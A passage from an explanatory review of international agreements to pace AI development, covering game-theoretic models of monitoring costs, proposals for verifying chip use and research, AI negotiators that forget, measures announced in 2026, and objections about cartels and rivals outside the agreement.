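
so q must be at least 32%. Inspectors don't need to catch every violation to deter a government that weighs costs and benefits this way. But if a government cheated anyway, it would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% takes more intensive monitoring. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but they show why a long pause, such as the five years in a plan by the AI Futures Project, would need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in computing power.

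Agreements are harder to police between countries that are more alike, because each side has less time to react. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement would be impossible at Gan's original monitoring cost. But Millidge expects rough equality to encourage cooperation, because it makes conquest harder.

Greater danger doesn't always make an agreement stronger either. A country deters cheating by threatening to restart its own programme, but if a race would probably end in disaster, it might prefer to let the cheater win. When Gan assumes an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from then until month 10. Countries could make the agreement last longer by also agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research,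 which extends it from 19 months to more than 25 in the main example.

### What inspectors could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), named after the chips that train most AI models, sorts the measures from eight proposed international agreements. One source lists up to a hundred policies. Some of the measures are familiar from arms control, such as using satellites to look for large buildings or the heat they give off.

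Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to tell what the chips inside them are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that several treaty proposals depend on tools that don't yet exist at the necessary standard, including chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

Inspectors also need equipment that neither side can secretly control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI computers, even when there is no processor that both sides trust. The record would give inspectors raw evidence of how the computers were used, but they would still have to work out whether that use broke the agreement.

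Controlling chips may not be enough if better algorithms let developers do more with fewer of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check compliance with limits on research. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor both the computers and the researchers. If AI takes over the research, monitoring people will reveal less, although the work would still need computers.

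Another obstacle is that inspections can expose secrets, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. A government that meant to keep the agreement might still refuse them, because the inspectors could learn how to attack its data centres or copy its models.

### AI negotiators that forget

AI might let rivals negotiate agreements and check compliance without exposing secrets. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that would forget everything except the deal. Similarly, an AI inspector could examine a data centre, report only whether the country had kept the agreement, and then be deleted.

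This could help with the problem Japan faced in 1904, when it could not prove its strength without revealing its plans. But even if the AI forgets a secret, the deal can reveal it. Suppose two countries are dividing a territory. Country A would secretly accept as little as 40% and country B as little as 45%, leaving 15% to share. If the AI splits this equally, A gets 47.5%. That is 7.5 points above A's minimum, so A can work out that B's minimum was 45%. The AI could hide B's minimum better by choosing at random among the deals both countries would accept.

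Countries would also have reasons to lie. If A claimed to need 50%, it would get 52.5%. If both countries exaggerated by ten percentage points, their demands would add up to 105% and the AI would find no deal, although one existed. An AI that could check military plans and equipment itself would be harder to fool than one that relied on what governments told it.

Both sides would also have to trust the negotiator. A country that built the AI might give it a hidden bias or keep a copy of its memory, and proving that neither had happened raises the same technical problems as inspecting a data centre. A negotiator that forgets what it learns also doesn't address the commitment problem, so rivals whose relative power was changing quickly would still need a way to enforce the deal.

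### Measures announced in 2026

Companies and governments took several steps towards restraint in 2026:

| Measure | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Support from AI company employees for building the tools that pacing would need | Any commitment from companies or governments |
| Amodei's proposal, September | Outside evaluators, coordination between companies and global cooperation | An agreed speed or a penalty for exceeding it |
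| White House Accord, September | Internal safety controls and outside auditors | A speed limit and legal force |
| US–China dialogue, September | Shared testing methods and a channel for warnings about serious incidents | Limits on development and inspections |

More than 1,300 people signed the letter, which Fudenberg and Koh list as a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The request is sensible if Gan is right that the cost of monitoring largely determines how long an agreement can last, though the effort would help only if the tools worked.

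In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. The heads of other leading AI companies soon expressed support. According to ANI, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Embedded evaluators are the measure closest to what Fudenberg and Koh recommend. Their example is METR, which could track a company's internal research so that rivals would discover sooner that the company had sped up. But this works only if the evaluators can promptly tell the rivals what they find, rather than reporting only to the company they are checking or publishing months later. The companies would also need to agree on what counted as going too fast and how they would respond.

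The White House Accord is voluntary, so the companies that signed it could ignore what its auditors found.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

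In a crisis, a warning channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack, but it wouldn't show either government whether the other is secretly speeding up. President Donald Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so he may still think restraint mainly helps China.

None of these measures, as announced, limits how fast anyone may develop AI. They could help create the conditions for an agreement on pace, especially by making progress easier to see.

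### Whether restraint would protect the leading companies

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who think government intervention would mainly protect established AI companies and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh's own model gives a reason to take this concern seriously, because firms in it choose pacing only when it makes them more money. Customers, who might prefer faster progress or lower prices, have no say. Companies fixing prices also watch one another and punish anyone who breaks the deal, so a regulator might struggle to tell an honest safety agreement from a cartel.

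The effect on smaller companies depends on what the agreement restricts. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits at the threshold while the follower races to catch up, which reduces the leader's advantage. A limit on only the most capable models could have a similar effect. But if every developer had to pay for expensive audits or apply for a licence, large companies could afford these requirements more easily and might face fewer new rivals.

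Like racing, an agreement could concentrate political power. If two leading countries paused together and prevented everyone else from catching up, they would make their lead permanent. Whoever captured an inspection agency that controlled the world's AI chips could decide who was allowed to build advanced AI. Assadi has the same worry about a world government. Inspectors who could report violations but not control chips would be less dangerous, but their threats would also be weaker.

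### Whether restraint would help rivals outside the agreement

The most common political objection to slowing AI development is that a country that slows down will help those that don't. Roussel and colleagues quote a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute who warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". When US Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

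Gan's calculations partly support them. Under a common rule, a very slow pace would suit American companies, with 0.06% of computing power going to capability research. But at that pace, a foreign rival six months behind would overtake them in about 14 months. To be sure of keeping the lead, they would have to put at least 0.85% into capability research.

Domestic rules could even make the world less safe. In Gan's scenario, if only the leading country is developing AI, a monthly limit on risk lowers the chance that its AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. If a less careful follower is racing behind it, the same limit raises the worldwide chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower spends more time developing similarly dangerous AI.

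But some restraint is possible without the follower's consent. If the leader paused for 12 months at the start and used the time for safety research, the worldwide chance of catastrophe would fall from 80% to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a pause by both countries. That pause would use up the leader's entire lead, so it could not safely wait any longer. If better security halved the follower's copying speed, the leader could pause for about 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 18%.

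These encouraging figures rest on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, perhaps because that country can then protect the world. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until it reaches the same level, the leader's one-year pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race. A two-year pause by both countries still leaves a 79% chance. Gan finds that the follower's safety research greatly affects that chance, so a leader that cannot persuade its rival to slow down might still gain by sharing its safety findings.
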